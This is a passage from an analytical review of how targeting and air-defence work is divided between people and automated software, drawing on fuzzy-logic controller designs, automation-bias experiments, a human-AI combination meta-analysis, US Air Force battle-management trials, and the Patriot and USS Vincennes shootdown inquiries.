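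Johnson and colleagues use the example of a blind person and a guide dog to explain how help can create further dependencies. The person needs the dog to find the way and, because the dog leads, also needs to be able to tell it where to go. Similarly, if the officer and the software can both call for an abort, someone has to settle before the strike what the crew should do when the software warns of people on the road and the officer tells them to continue.

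Johnson and his colleagues tried the method on robots in the DARPA Virtual Robotics Challenge, a simulated disaster-response competition with 26 teams from eight countries. A competition is weak evidence for a design method, because the teams also differed in other ways, including their software and their operators' skill. The method also doesn't account for the effort of coordinating. Johnson and his colleagues caution that too much information can be as harmful as too little, but they don't directly address how to limit that effort. Each cell in the right-hand columns of the table above gives a busy person something else to look at or press. To decide which cells are worth including, a designer would need to know how often the track breaks and how many tankers an analyst catches.

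Roth, Sushereba and Militello reviewed function allocation methods in 2019 and found that most documented projects had used only one. They recommend combining four activities: analysing what the work demands, exploring different ways of dividing it, examining interdependencies in both routine and unexpected conditions, and comparing the trade-offs between the alternatives. A staff that followed their advice would fill in the table above again for a day when the data link failed.

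### A controller that decides when people check

Some designers want the software to choose how much people check during an attack. *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, by Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff of the US Army War College, describes a controller that would do this. They are concerned that in a large war, sensors and classifiers could quickly produce thousands of possible targets, each of which would have to wait for an analyst to look at it.

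The controller takes two inputs, each from 0 to 100. One is the classifier's confidence that the object is a target of a given type, and the other is the risk tolerance the commander sets on a dial. Nine rules combine low, moderate and high values of the two. People do the most checking when both values are low and the least when both are high.

The design uses fuzzy logic, in which a number can belong partly to two categories. In the paper's worked example, a tolerance of 33 is half low and half moderate, and a confidence of 66 is half moderate and half high. Four rules therefore apply, each with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A rule contributes 0 for minimum checking, 0.5 for moderate and 1 for maximum. If two of the four rules call for moderate checking, one for minimum and one for maximum, the weighted average is 0.5. Results from 0.25 to 0.75 mean moderate checking, so a small change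 in confidence doesn't switch the system between minimum and maximum checking.

The controller then sends the target down one of three routes. With maximum involvement, a person verifies the output of every stage that software performs. With minimum involvement, software performs every stage except the last, in which an officer validates the target and authorizes the attack. The moderate route is the same, except that a person steps in if the classifier's confidence or the estimate of collateral risk fails a strict threshold. People always perform the last stage, which Lowrance and colleagues call a failsafe.

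The design is a form of dynamic allocation. It assumes that the stages are largely independent, so that the officer's final check is equally good whether or not an analyst has looked at the target first. Under the minimum route, the officer receives targets that no person has examined and must do the analyst's work as well as weigh the law and the commander's guidance. Unless the screen shows which route a target took, the officer may also assume that an analyst has already checked it.

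The inputs are also correlated with the officer's workload. Commanders are likely to turn the dial up when their forces are in danger, and Lowrance and colleagues give the example of troops about to be overrun. Targets are likely to be arriving fastest at such moments, so the controller would remove the early checks when there was the least time for the last one.

Confidence is also an unreliable guide to which cases most need a person. Lowrance and colleagues note that a classifier trained on summer images of exposed vehicles is likely to make mistakes with partly hidden vehicles in winter. It can still report high confidence when it is wrong, and the controller would then relax the checking. The score doesn't help with launchers the classifier missed, because the controller only handles detections. To catch those, the paper proposes having analysts spot-check images without cues from the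 software.

Lowrance and colleagues present a design and propose experiments as future work, so nobody knows yet how much these weaknesses matter. A designer could add more inputs to the controller, such as the number of targets waiting for the officer.

### What a reviewer adds to a classifier

Much can depend on the person at the last stage, as an invented example shows. Sensors record 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are launchers. The classifier flags 95 of the launchers and 5 percent of the 9,900 other vehicles, or 495. These rates are good, but only 95 of its 590 flags are correct because launchers are so rare.

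A reviewer then accepts or rejects each flag. Working from the images alone, the reviewer accepts 90 percent of the true flags and 10 percent of the false ones. Suppose the word "launcher" on the screen sways the reviewer into accepting 97 percent of the true flags and 50 percent of the false ones. The table gives average results.

| | Launchers on the list | Wrong vehicles on the list | Share correct |
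|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| Reviewer accepts 90% of true and 10% of false flags | 85.5 | 49.5 | 63% |
| Reviewer accepts 97% of true and 50% of false flags | 92 | 248 | 27% |

The odds that a vehicle on the final list is a launcher equal the odds among the flags multiplied by the ratio of the reviewer's two acceptance rates:

(95 ÷ 495) × (0.90 ÷ 0.10) = 1.73, or 63 percent correct

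(95 ÷ 495) × (0.97 ÷ 0.50) = 0.37, or 27 percent correct

The swayed reviewer finds about seven more launchers than the careful reviewer but passes about 198 more wrong vehicles, roughly thirty for each extra launcher. Even if engineers halved the classifier's false flags, only 43 percent of the swayed reviewer's list would be correct. They would have to cut the false flags from 495 to about 107 to make that list as accurate as the careful reviewer's list with the original classifier.

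Either side in the dispute over the Fitts list could use this formula, which multiplies a figure for the machine by a figure for the person. But the person's figure depends on the software, as it did with the strict and loose settings. A staff that tested its reviewer on unlabelled images would predict that 63 percent of its target list was correct, when the actual figure could be 27 percent. Experiments are needed to measure how much labels sway people in practice.

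A reviewer's error rate also depends on the test images. Most of the 10,000 vehicles might be cars, which no reviewer would mistake for a launcher, while the 495 false flags are vehicles that looked enough like launchers for the software to flag them. They will include tankers and cranes, which a person may also mistake for launchers. A reviewer who wrongly accepts 10 percent of ordinary vehicles may accept many more of these, even without seeing a label.

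Reviewing 590 flags at a minute each would also take one person nine hours and fifty minutes, and a launcher confirmed at the end may have left long before. To finish in two hours, the reviewer could spend about twelve seconds on each flag.

The controller is meant to shorten this queue, but with the same figures it moves work from the analyst to the officer. If an analyst reviews all 590 flags as carefully as the reviewer who works from the images alone, the officer receives 135 vehicles, of which 37 percent are wrong. If the controller instead lets 150 flags skip the analyst because the classifier is highly confident about them, and 70 of those are launchers, the analyst reviews only 440 flags and accepts 64. The officer then receives 214 vehicles, of which 57 percent are wrong.

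If the officer also takes a minute for each vehicle, the controller saves the analyst 150 minutes but adds 79 minutes to the officer's work. If the officer has only two hours, the time for each vehicle falls from 53 seconds to 34. Neither of the controller's two inputs measures that reduction, so the controller would keep exempting flags while the officer fell further behind.

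## Experiments with simulated targeting tasks

Since at least 1990, psychologists have measured how far a machine's advice sways people by giving them simulated targets and an aid that is sometimes wrong. These experiments can supply the kind of figure that was invented for the 10,000-vehicle example. They also bear on the joint cognitive systems school's three predictions: that a human and a machine together can do worse than the better of the two alone, that automating one step changes how people perform the others, and that people recover badly from a machine's failure if the design has not kept them informed and in practice.

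### Aids that inform and aids that recommend

Crocoll and Coury (1990), in *Status or Recommendation*, had people identify aircraft in a simulated air defence task and decide whether to engage them. One group's aid reported status (what the aircraft appeared to be), another group's aid recommended what to do, and a third group got both. All three aids helped when they were right. When they were wrong, the people who had only the status information lost the least accuracy. A plausible reason is that someone told only what an aircraft appears to be still has to work out what to do, and may notice in the process that something doesn't fit.

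Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) tested the idea further in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*. Eighteen people matched enemy targets with friendly units that could attack them. One aid supplied information relevant to the choice. Three others recommended pairings, ranging from a ranked list of the possibilities to a single best choice. The aids were right 80 percent of the time in one condition and 60 percent in the other. Reliable aids made people faster. In the 80 percent condition, wrong recommendations reduced accuracy more than wrong information did, for all three types of recommendation. In the 60 percent condition, both kinds of error reduced accuracy.

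Sharkey accepts software that offers a list of targets but rejects software that recommends a single target, because he thinks a single recommendation invites automation bias. The 2007 result is evidence against this distinction, since ranked lists also did harm. But the study had only eighteen participants, and an unranked list might do less harm than a ranked one.

An aid that does more harm when it is wrong can still be the better aid overall. Suppose, with invented figures, that people choose correctly 96 percent of the time after a right recommendation and 40 percent after a wrong one. With an aid that only informs, the figures are 92 and 65 percent. If both aids are right 80 percent of the time, the averages are:

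recommendation: (0.80 × 96) + (0.20 × 40) = 84.8 percent

information: (0.80 × 92) + (0.20 × 65) = 86.6 percent

If both aids are right 95 percent of the time, the recommendation does better, by 93.2 percent to 90.7. The two do equally well when the aids are right about 86 percent of the time. A headquarters therefore needs to know how reliable its software is on the day it is used. A classifier that scored 95 percent on exercise images may score 80 percent against camouflaged vehicles in winter, and the staff would then do better with an aid that only informs them.

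Consistent with these results, *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (2007) recommends a high level of automation for handling information but only a moderate level for making decisions, unless the decision automation is fully reliable.

Moderate automation also has drawbacks. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, describe two displays for assigning missiles to missions. One gave detailed information about the missiles and missions, with some simple filtering. The other presented the same information graphically and used a search algorithm to narrow the choices. In preliminary trials, military users generally agreed the detailed display made them work too hard, but felt the graphical one left out detail they needed to understand the problem completely.

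In the launcher strike, informing an officer is close to recommending a strike. The label "launcher" only describes a vehicle, but the commander has already put launchers among the highest-priority targets, so an officer who believes the label has most of the reason to strike. A status aid lets people judge for themselves only if they can check it against something else, such as a second image or a report from the ground.

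### Supervising many things at once

Cummings and her colleagues also summarize a 2004 experiment by Cummings and Guerlain in which operators supervised 8, 12 or 16 Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight, with new targets appearing every two or four minutes. The operators did not steer the missiles and intervened only to plan and supervise. At both rates, their performance and situational awareness were significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12. Air traffic studies had found a similar decline beyond 16 aircraft.

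This division is consistent with a Fitts list, because the machines steer and the people plan. But the list doesn't show that the arrangement works with twelve missiles and begins to fail with sixteen. That limit won't carry over to other work. An officer who checks vehicle labels may reach a limit much sooner or much later, and only a test of that job would show when.

In a 2004 study by Durlach, people watched a military map for changes in the position of icons, such as enemy units. They noticed 79 percent of the changes, but only 37 percent when something distracting, such as a window closing, happened on the screen at the same time.

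Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009) used this kind of lapse as a signal in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*. In their simulation, one person supervised a drone and a ground robot on a reconnaissance mission of about five minutes. When the drone picked up a possible target, the person had six seconds to open it and mark it as enemy or unknown. The robot sometimes stopped at an obstacle or a place of interest and waited for instructions. The person also had to answer messages that carried the right call sign and notice when an icon on the map moved.

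Participants worked in three conditions: entirely by hand, with software that recognized the drone's targets, and with the same software available only while their detection of map changes was below a threshold. With either version of the software, they noticed more changes, knew more about the situation and reported less workload than they did by hand. The software that came on only when needed improved change detection and workload significantly more than the software that was always available.

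This result bears on the second prediction. The software helped only with the drone's targets, yet people also became better at watching the map, which nobody had automated. A literal reading of the Fitts list predicts no change in map-watching, and critics of automation more often report losses than gains. Bradshaw and colleagues' table lists relief from work as a promised benefit that machines tend not to deliver, but the software did deliver it in this simulation.

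One reason may be that the experimenters set the pace. The drone found a fixed number of targets, so participants used the time that the software saved to look at the map. A headquarters that sets its own pace might lose this gain by handling more targets, in line with the law of stretched systems.

The design also suggests another input for Lowrance and colleagues' targeting controller, which takes no account of how people are coping. A headquarters could occasionally move an icon on an officer's map and slow the queue if the officer missed the change. Cummings and colleagues warn that such measures are specific to one task, can change how people naturally work and may sample performance too rarely when conditions change fast. Slowing the queue would also be safer than switching on more automation, because officers are least able to check an automated aid when they are falling behind.

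### Advice that was random

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with a simulated drone on how readily people give up their own judgment about whom to kill. Participants saw eight aerial pictures of buildings for 650 milliseconds each. Each picture had a check mark for enemies or a tilde for civilian allies. One picture then came back without its mark, and participants had to say which mark it had carried and how confident they were. A robot gave its opinion, participants answered again, and then they chose whether to fire a missile. Each person did this twelve times.

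To make people take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. The robot introduced itself as fallible and told participants that the decision was theirs. Participants did not know that the robot could not see the pictures. It agreed with half of their first answers and disagreed with the other half, regardless of whether those answers were correct.

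| | Laboratory experiment | Online experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 undergraduates | 423 US adults |
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers kept when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions on firing reversed when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Answers correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

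The robot lowered accuracy only when it disagreed with people, because they almost never changed an answer it had endorsed. If the half of the trials in which it agreed was as hard as the half in which it disagreed, accuracy over all twelve fell from about 72 to 63 percent in the laboratory and from 65 to 53 percent online. The robot alone would have scored 50 percent. The first prediction holds here, since the pair did worse than the person would have done alone.

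In the 10,000-vehicle example, the label "launcher" led the reviewer to reverse 44 percent of correct rejections. Holbrook's participants reversed their judgments more often, but they were relying on their memory of a picture they had seen for less than a second. A reviewer with a clear image on the screen would probably do so less often.

The robot's appearance mattered little. A life-sized robot in the room had no more influence than the same robot on a screen. Online, people reversed 67.9 percent of their answers when a humanlike robot disagreed and 65.1 percent when a plain machine disagreed through a text box. The online comparison is more useful here because targeting software resembles the text box more than the robot.

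Participants also made their own choice before they heard the robot's advice, as an officer would if the software withheld its label until the officer had identified the vehicle. Most still changed their choice when the robot disagreed. Those who did had rated their confidence at about 49 out of 100, against 66 for those who did not. Choosing first may protect people better than seeing the label first, a comparison these experiments did not make, but it is clearly not enough when the person is unsure. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate for a set period before the advice appears, or showing it only on request. Their evidence that such measures work comes from an experiment on planning healthy meals.

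Some of the behavior they describe as overtrust looks more reasonable than that word suggests. Participants never learned whether an answer was correct, and those online rated the robot's ability at the task well above their own, at 3.8 against 2.9 on a five-point scale. Someone who believes an adviser is the better judge should follow its advice. Participants also could not easily have told from the robot's behavior that it was random. Given the accuracy of the laboratory participants, a robot that was right 90 percent of the time would have disagreed with them about four times in twelve, and the random one disagreed six times. Their mistake was to assume at the start that the robot was competent.

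This deference differs from automation bias because Holbrook's participants had nothing else to check the advice against. The experiments measure how much unearned trust people place in a machine when they can't check it, but not how often people fail to check when they can. The experiments also had no human adviser for comparison, so participants might have shown some of the same deference to any confident colleague.

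It is mildly reassuring that people who first identified civilians were less likely to change their minds than people who first identified enemies. Holbrook and colleagues infer that unreliable advice may be less able to make people harm someone than to make them hold back.

### When a pair does worse than its better member

Random advice is an extreme case. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) looked at real systems. They collected every experiment they could find from January 2020 to June 2023 that reported results for people alone, AI alone and the two together. From 5,126 papers they kept 74, which described 106 experiments and yielded 370 comparisons. The tasks were mostly civilian.

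Hedges' g measures each comparison as the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The average combines two opposite results. The combination outperformed both people alone and the AI alone when people were the better of the two (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same interface for different tasks. The last column of the table gives a rough ceiling on the combination's accuracy, which is how often at least one of the two would have been right if their errors were unrelated.

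| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |

The pair came close to the ceiling on the bird task, so people must usually have known which answer to trust when they and the AI disagreed. The pair fell far short on the review task. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine.

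If so, adding a person to a targeting program helps least where the program is strongest. The experiments predate today's systems, and AI has probably overtaken people at more of these tasks since. On those tasks, the evidence suggests that a person who can overrule the software would, on average, lower its accuracy. That isn't enough reason to remove the person, because a commander may need someone to notice things the software wasn't built to detect, such as the tractor on the road, and accuracy scores for labelling vehicles don't measure that.

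The losses confirm the joint cognitive systems school's first prediction, but most of the experiments did not divide the work as a Fitts list would. The AI and the person each made a complete decision, and the person usually made the final one. Only 3 of the 106 experiments assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance. Their average effect was positive (g = 0.22), but the confidence interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be anything from a moderate loss to a large gain. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that the decision tasks would have gone better if the AI had done only the parts at which it clearly surpassed people, which is close to what defenders of the list would say.

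The results also cast some doubt on the school's favorite remedy. Bradshaw and colleagues want people to see and understand what a machine is doing, but in these experiments neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference on average. Members of the school could answer that a short explanation beside a verdict is a poor substitute for designing the work jointly. That may be right, but then a headquarters can't expect much from adding a confidence score to each label.

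These figures warrant some caution because the experiments differ greatly. An estimated 98 percent, nearly, of the variation in the main result reflects real differences between experiments and not chance. Choosing the better performer after seeing the scores can also make the baseline slightly too high, because when the two score similarly, the higher scorer may have been lucky. The collection also leaves out tasks that neither a person nor an AI can do alone, where working together might matter most.

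### The Air Force's battle management trials

Armed forces have begun to run trials of their own. The US Air Force calls its series the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. DASH concerns battle management, the work of directing aircraft and other forces during a fight, including matching weapons to targets. Three events took place in Las Vegas in 2025.

At the first DASH sprint, in April, developers from industry and an Air Force software team spent two weeks with serving personnel building small programs to speed up battle management decisions. CSIAC's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* describes scenarios based on the Transformational Model, the Air Force's scheme for battle management. Henley (2025), in the Air Force's publication of the same article, quotes Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the team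 running the sprint, as saying that machine support can "dramatically reduce decision time and improve decision quality".

In the second event, held in the summer, machines gave recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as human teams working without them, according to Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement*. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *Human machine teaming in battle management* describes machines in the third event, in September, exploring many courses of action, of which only some are carried out. In the trials as reported, software generates the options and battle managers act on a few of them.

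The thirtyfold increase in options measures the software's output, and it also creates the new task of reviewing them. Suppose a team of people would draw up three plans and the software draws up ninety. A battle manager who spent twenty seconds on each would need half an hour to read them all. In practice the manager will look at the few that the software ranks highest, so the software will be recommending plans as well as providing information. The unread plans might still be useful if the situation changes and the software can bring up one that now fits, which is the reason Wright-Patterson Air Force Base gives for exploring so many.

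The people who reported these results had an interest in them. *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (Henley, 2025) reports that the Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System team, which develops this kind of technology, led the second trial. Its partners included the Air Force Research Laboratory's 711th Human Performance Wing. Henley wrote for the command and control wing whose squadron hosted the event. These interests don't make the figures wrong, but quality is harder to measure than speed. A convincing test of quality would have experienced battle managers score the plans without knowing which came from people and which from software.

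Indian Defense News' *U.S. Air Force Reveals AI Outperformed Human Planners* (2026) reports that at the autumn event, AI tools from six developers planned faster than experienced officers, with better tactical options and fewer errors. This account is second-hand and deserves little weight by itself. If it is accurate, battle management is a task where AI alone beats people alone, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-AI combinations tend to do worse than AI alone on such tasks. The Air Force would then need to compare the team with the software by itself, the most important comparison for a program named after human-machine teaming.

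The trials were more realistic than laboratory experiments. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, whose squadron hosted the second event, told the U.S. Department of War that his unit tests new tools under conditions that resemble real battle management. Serving operators also worked alongside the developers, much as the joint cognitive systems school would advise. Developers who see battle managers ignore a tool's plans can quickly change how it displays them.

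### Short sessions and fixed roles

Laboratory experimenters fix the division of work in advance so that they can compare conditions. The participant gets a status aid or a recommendation aid and can't ask for the other. In a real headquarters, people rearrange the work. They learn to ignore one kind of alert, ask a colleague to watch the map, or start approving labels in batches. An experiment that prevents these adaptations can't show whether they repair a bad division of tasks or make it worse.

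Many participants have been students or other civilians. Parasuraman and colleagues' preliminary experiment used sixteen people aged 18 to 26 for about two hours each, and Holbrook and colleagues say their task bears no resemblance to military procedures. Vaccaro and colleagues did not find that the type of participant made a significant difference, which slightly weakens the objection that civilians are unrepresentative. However, an image analyst with ten years' experience might be more confident identifying a tanker than a student is identifying a tilde, and the participants who resisted the robot were more confident than those who gave way.

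Short sessions are a more serious weakness for the third prediction, because people don't lose skills in twelve trials or get bored in five minutes. The 2007 experiment, which included wrong recommendations, shows that people miss errors in an aid that is new to them. An officer who has used the same classifier for a year might do better, having learned which tankers it confuses with launchers, or might no longer check its recommendations.

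The mix of cases is also artificial. In Holbrook's task, half of the marked pictures showed enemies. On the forest road, one vehicle in a hundred might be a launcher, and an officer who expects few launchers may treat a warning very differently from a student who expects one every other time. Experimenters avoid rare targets because, at one launcher per hundred vehicles, a participant would have to examine a thousand images to see ten.

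A service trial could avoid several of these problems at once. The Air Force could bring the same battle managers back after they had used the software for six months, give them rare targets, let them organize the work as they liked, and make the software fail without warning.

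## Accident investigations of automated air defence

Patriot missile crews in the 2003 Iraq war worked under conditions much like those of such a trial. Real targets were rare, and the crews had learned to trust software that made mistakes without warning. Official inquiries later reconstructed what the software did and what the crews knew. An earlier US inquiry had done the same for the cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Inquiries like these record how a planned division of work held up in combat, although they can't vary one condition and hold the rest fixed, as an experiment can.

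### How Patriot crews came to rely on automatic fire

Patriot's radar tracks objects in the air and its software classifies them. In automatic mode, the system then fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, explains how the automatic mode became normal.

Engineers took the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an early 1970s system for stopping a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there is more traffic and more chance of mistaking one object for another. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews used it against Iraqi ballistic missiles in the 1991 Gulf War because an interception is too fast and complex for people to control each step. Hawley says the Army came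 out of that war trusting the automatic mode far too much.

A Fitts list supports using the machine for interception. The harder task in 2003 was to tell whether there was a missile at all.

### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the RAF board of inquiry. As the Tornado began its descent, the radar display showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The Patriot crew fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

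| Function | Who performed it | What the board found |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the aircraft | Patriot's radar and software | No fault reported |
| Classify it | Patriot's software | The criteria were so broad that a descending aircraft met them |
| Ask whether it was friendly | Identification equipment on the ground and in the aircraft | The Tornado didn't reply, and the battery lacked one set of codes |
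| Compare it with other information | The crew | The battery had no direct link to its headquarters |
| Decide whether to fire | The crew | They had about one minute |

The classification criteria, set long before the crew saw the symbol, covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The board thought the criteria should have matched the threat from Iraq. It also concluded that the Tornado's identification equipment had failed, probably through a loss of power that the cockpit instruments didn't show.

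The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognize a friendly aircraft with broken equipment. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had given them little practice in spotting false alarms. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

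Accounts differ on how much the crew decided. The Ministry of Defence writes that the crew launched the missile. Cummings and colleagues say that crews typically left Patriot in automatic mode, which gives an operator about 15 seconds to reject the software's decision, and Hawley also blames reliance on that mode. The RAF board's account deserves more weight for this engagement because the board had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries.

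Having this crew do the classification instead of the software would have helped little, because the symbol and the missing reply both came through their own equipment and they had almost nothing else to judge by. The joint cognitive systems school better explains their part in the accident, since they still had to decide whether to fire but lacked the information, time or training to decide well. SpaceNews, by contrast, reported a later Pentagon finding as a sign that Patriot had too much autonomy and that the software had a task that belonged to people.

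A defender of the Fitts list could reply that tighter criteria would have prevented the launch even with the same crew and radio. That is probably true, and it would only require the machine to do its own task better. Ivor Caplin, a junior defence minister, told Parliament that several factors contributed and no single cause was to blame (Caplin, 2004), so changing either the software or the crew's situation might have been enough.

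### An extra human step and the F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders had batteries put their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode but couldn't fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. According to Hawley, commanders apparently wanted a second look before each engagement.

On 2 April the system reported a false ballistic missile track, which Hawley attributes to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only that the batteries should prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker, searching for the missile, detected a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the interceptor shot it down, killing the pilot.

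The standby rule required a person's order before a launch, but the order that the director understood as "prepare" also gave the software permission to fire. Woods and colleagues had found the same mode confusion in cockpits and operating rooms. This is the strongest evidence in the Patriot inquiries against treating a human step as a safeguard in itself.

The accident doesn't discredit function allocation altogether. In semi-automatic mode, the ambiguous order alone could not have caused a launch, because an operator would have had to authorize it. However, an operator who saw a ballistic missile on the screen might still have done so.

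An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not stopping the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought the board was judging him unfairly, with hindsight, and that the crews in both accidents had done what the Army trained them to do.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005) reviewed Patriot's performance over the whole campaign and judged its missile defence a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and recorded eight successes and one probable success. They also shot down the two friendly aircraft, and in a third incident a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery.

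The board identified three shortfalls. The encrypted identification system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Air defence systems did not share enough data, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in thirty days, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile.

Patriot batteries shot down a friendly aircraft only about once in every 20,500 sorties. Because real targets were scarce, as in the 10,000-vehicle example, these mistakes still made up two of the batteries' eleven engagements. The best division of work therefore depends partly on what else is in the sky, which can change from one war to the next even if the software doesn't.

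### Hawley's analysis

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". His question led to a study by Hawley's laboratory. Fitts's group had warned in 1951 of much the same problem for people who must suddenly take over from machines.

In *The Human Side of Automation*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) argue that automation turns operators into supervisors, a different job that calls for different displays, selection and training. They use Thomas Sheridan's distinction between sharing and trading control. People and computers share control when they handle different parts of a job at the same time. They trade control when one hands the job to the other, as when a Patriot operator switches to automatic mode.

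A Fitts list helps with sharing a task, because it suggests which parts should go to the human and which to the machine. Trading a task requires deciding when to hand it over and when to take it back. Patriot operators had few ways to take it back, because in automatic mode they could do little to influence the software's engagement decisions beyond stopping a launch.

Hawley accepts automatic fire because a mass missile attack could overwhelm operators who insisted on controlling each engagement, and he considers too little trust in the machine a danger as well. He objects to what he calls residual functions, the tasks that automation leaves to people. In Patriot these were watching for rare errors and stepping in within seconds, and he thinks people do both badly however willing they are.

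Hawley says he put most of this in an unpublished 1992 paper, and that a member of the Army's investigating team told him it had predicted everything that happened to Patriot. The published version dates from 2005 and discusses the 2003 accidents, so it can't show how specific the original prediction was. *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense* (Hawley, 1994) does show that he was writing about the subject for the Army nine years before the war.

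### What the armed forces changed

After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Later changes were less drastic. The table lists the main ones, along with one that the Army did not make, and the frame each most naturally follows from.

| Change | Frame that suggests it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Move the decision to fire to the Air Force | Fitts list, because the Air Force is better placed to decide | In force within weeks, and a similar rule still applied in 2017 |
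| Teach crews to question the software's classification | Joint cognitive systems | The Army added it to courses that it didn't lengthen much |
| Keep crews in the job until they are expert | Joint cognitive systems | Not done by 2017, according to Hawley |
| Connect batteries to other air defence systems | Joint cognitive systems | In 2005 the Pentagon planned it for Patriot's successor |
| Warn aircrew of every identification failure | Either | The RAF was modifying its Tornados in 2004 |

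The Air Force's rule was the clearest reallocation, and it was quick to impose. Hawley thinks it left Patriot unable to do its job, because a ballistic missile often arrives before distant headquarters can approve a shot. Iraq fired no more missiles at the defended areas, so nobody learned how much the rule would have weakened their defence.

The Defense Science Board combined the two frames by recommending more operator control and adding that this would require changes in software, displays and training. The Tornado shootdown shows why those changes matter, since the Patriot crew could have held fire but saw no reason to.

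### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, which served both military and civilian aircraft. Seven minutes later two of the ship's missiles hit the airliner, which was carrying about 290 people. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared the crew's testimony with data tapes from Aegis, the ship's combat system.

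The tapes show the aircraft climbing steadily. In the last minute, however, an operator reported that it was descending, and the officer in charge of air threats passed this on to the captain, Will Rogers. Medical specialists suggested that the operator, under stress and convinced that he was watching an Iranian F-14 fighter, had rejected data that didn't fit. The officer could have read the correct altitude on his own console, but he testified that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable. He believed a colleague over correct data from a machine, which is the reverse of the automation bias seen in laboratory studies.

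The senior officers shared four large screens that showed each aircraft's position, course and speed but could not show its altitude in real time. Altitude appeared only on individual consoles, and the captain normally relied on operators he thought were better at reading them.

The crew may also have mistaken the airliner for an F-14 because the task was poorly divided. Aegis tracked the airliner automatically, but an operator had to set by hand the distance at which the equipment picked up identification signals. He had set it to the area of the airfield. As the airliner flew on, the equipment probably picked up a signal from a military aircraft still on the ground. Pritchett and her colleagues would count this as an incoherent allocation, because tracking the aircraft and picking up its signals were parts of a single judgment.

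Both frames lead to the same remedy for the altitude error. On a Fitts list, measuring altitude and reporting its direction is machine work. For the joint cognitive systems school, the right information was on board but did not reach the captain in a usable form. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended that the Navy look into showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens. He also wanted a senior officer to confirm any report that changed the picture just before firing. This second measure does not follow from a Fitts list alone, because it concerns how people check one another.

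A better display might not have saved the airliner. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought the false report of a descent may have been pivotal. He issued a letter of censure to the officer who had passed it on, but the Secretary of Defense later withdrew it. Crowe doubted that the report was decisive, because it reached the captain only 20 to 30 seconds before he decided to fire. By then the captain faced an aircraft from a military airfield that was flying straight at him and ignoring warnings. Crowe also placed the main responsibility on Iran, though as the senior US military officer he was not a neutral judge.

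On the Vincennes, the sensors correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew got this wrong. In the Patriot case, the software misclassified a Tornado and the crew accepted the classification. Someone who studied only the Vincennes might therefore give machines more of the work than someone who studied only Patriot.

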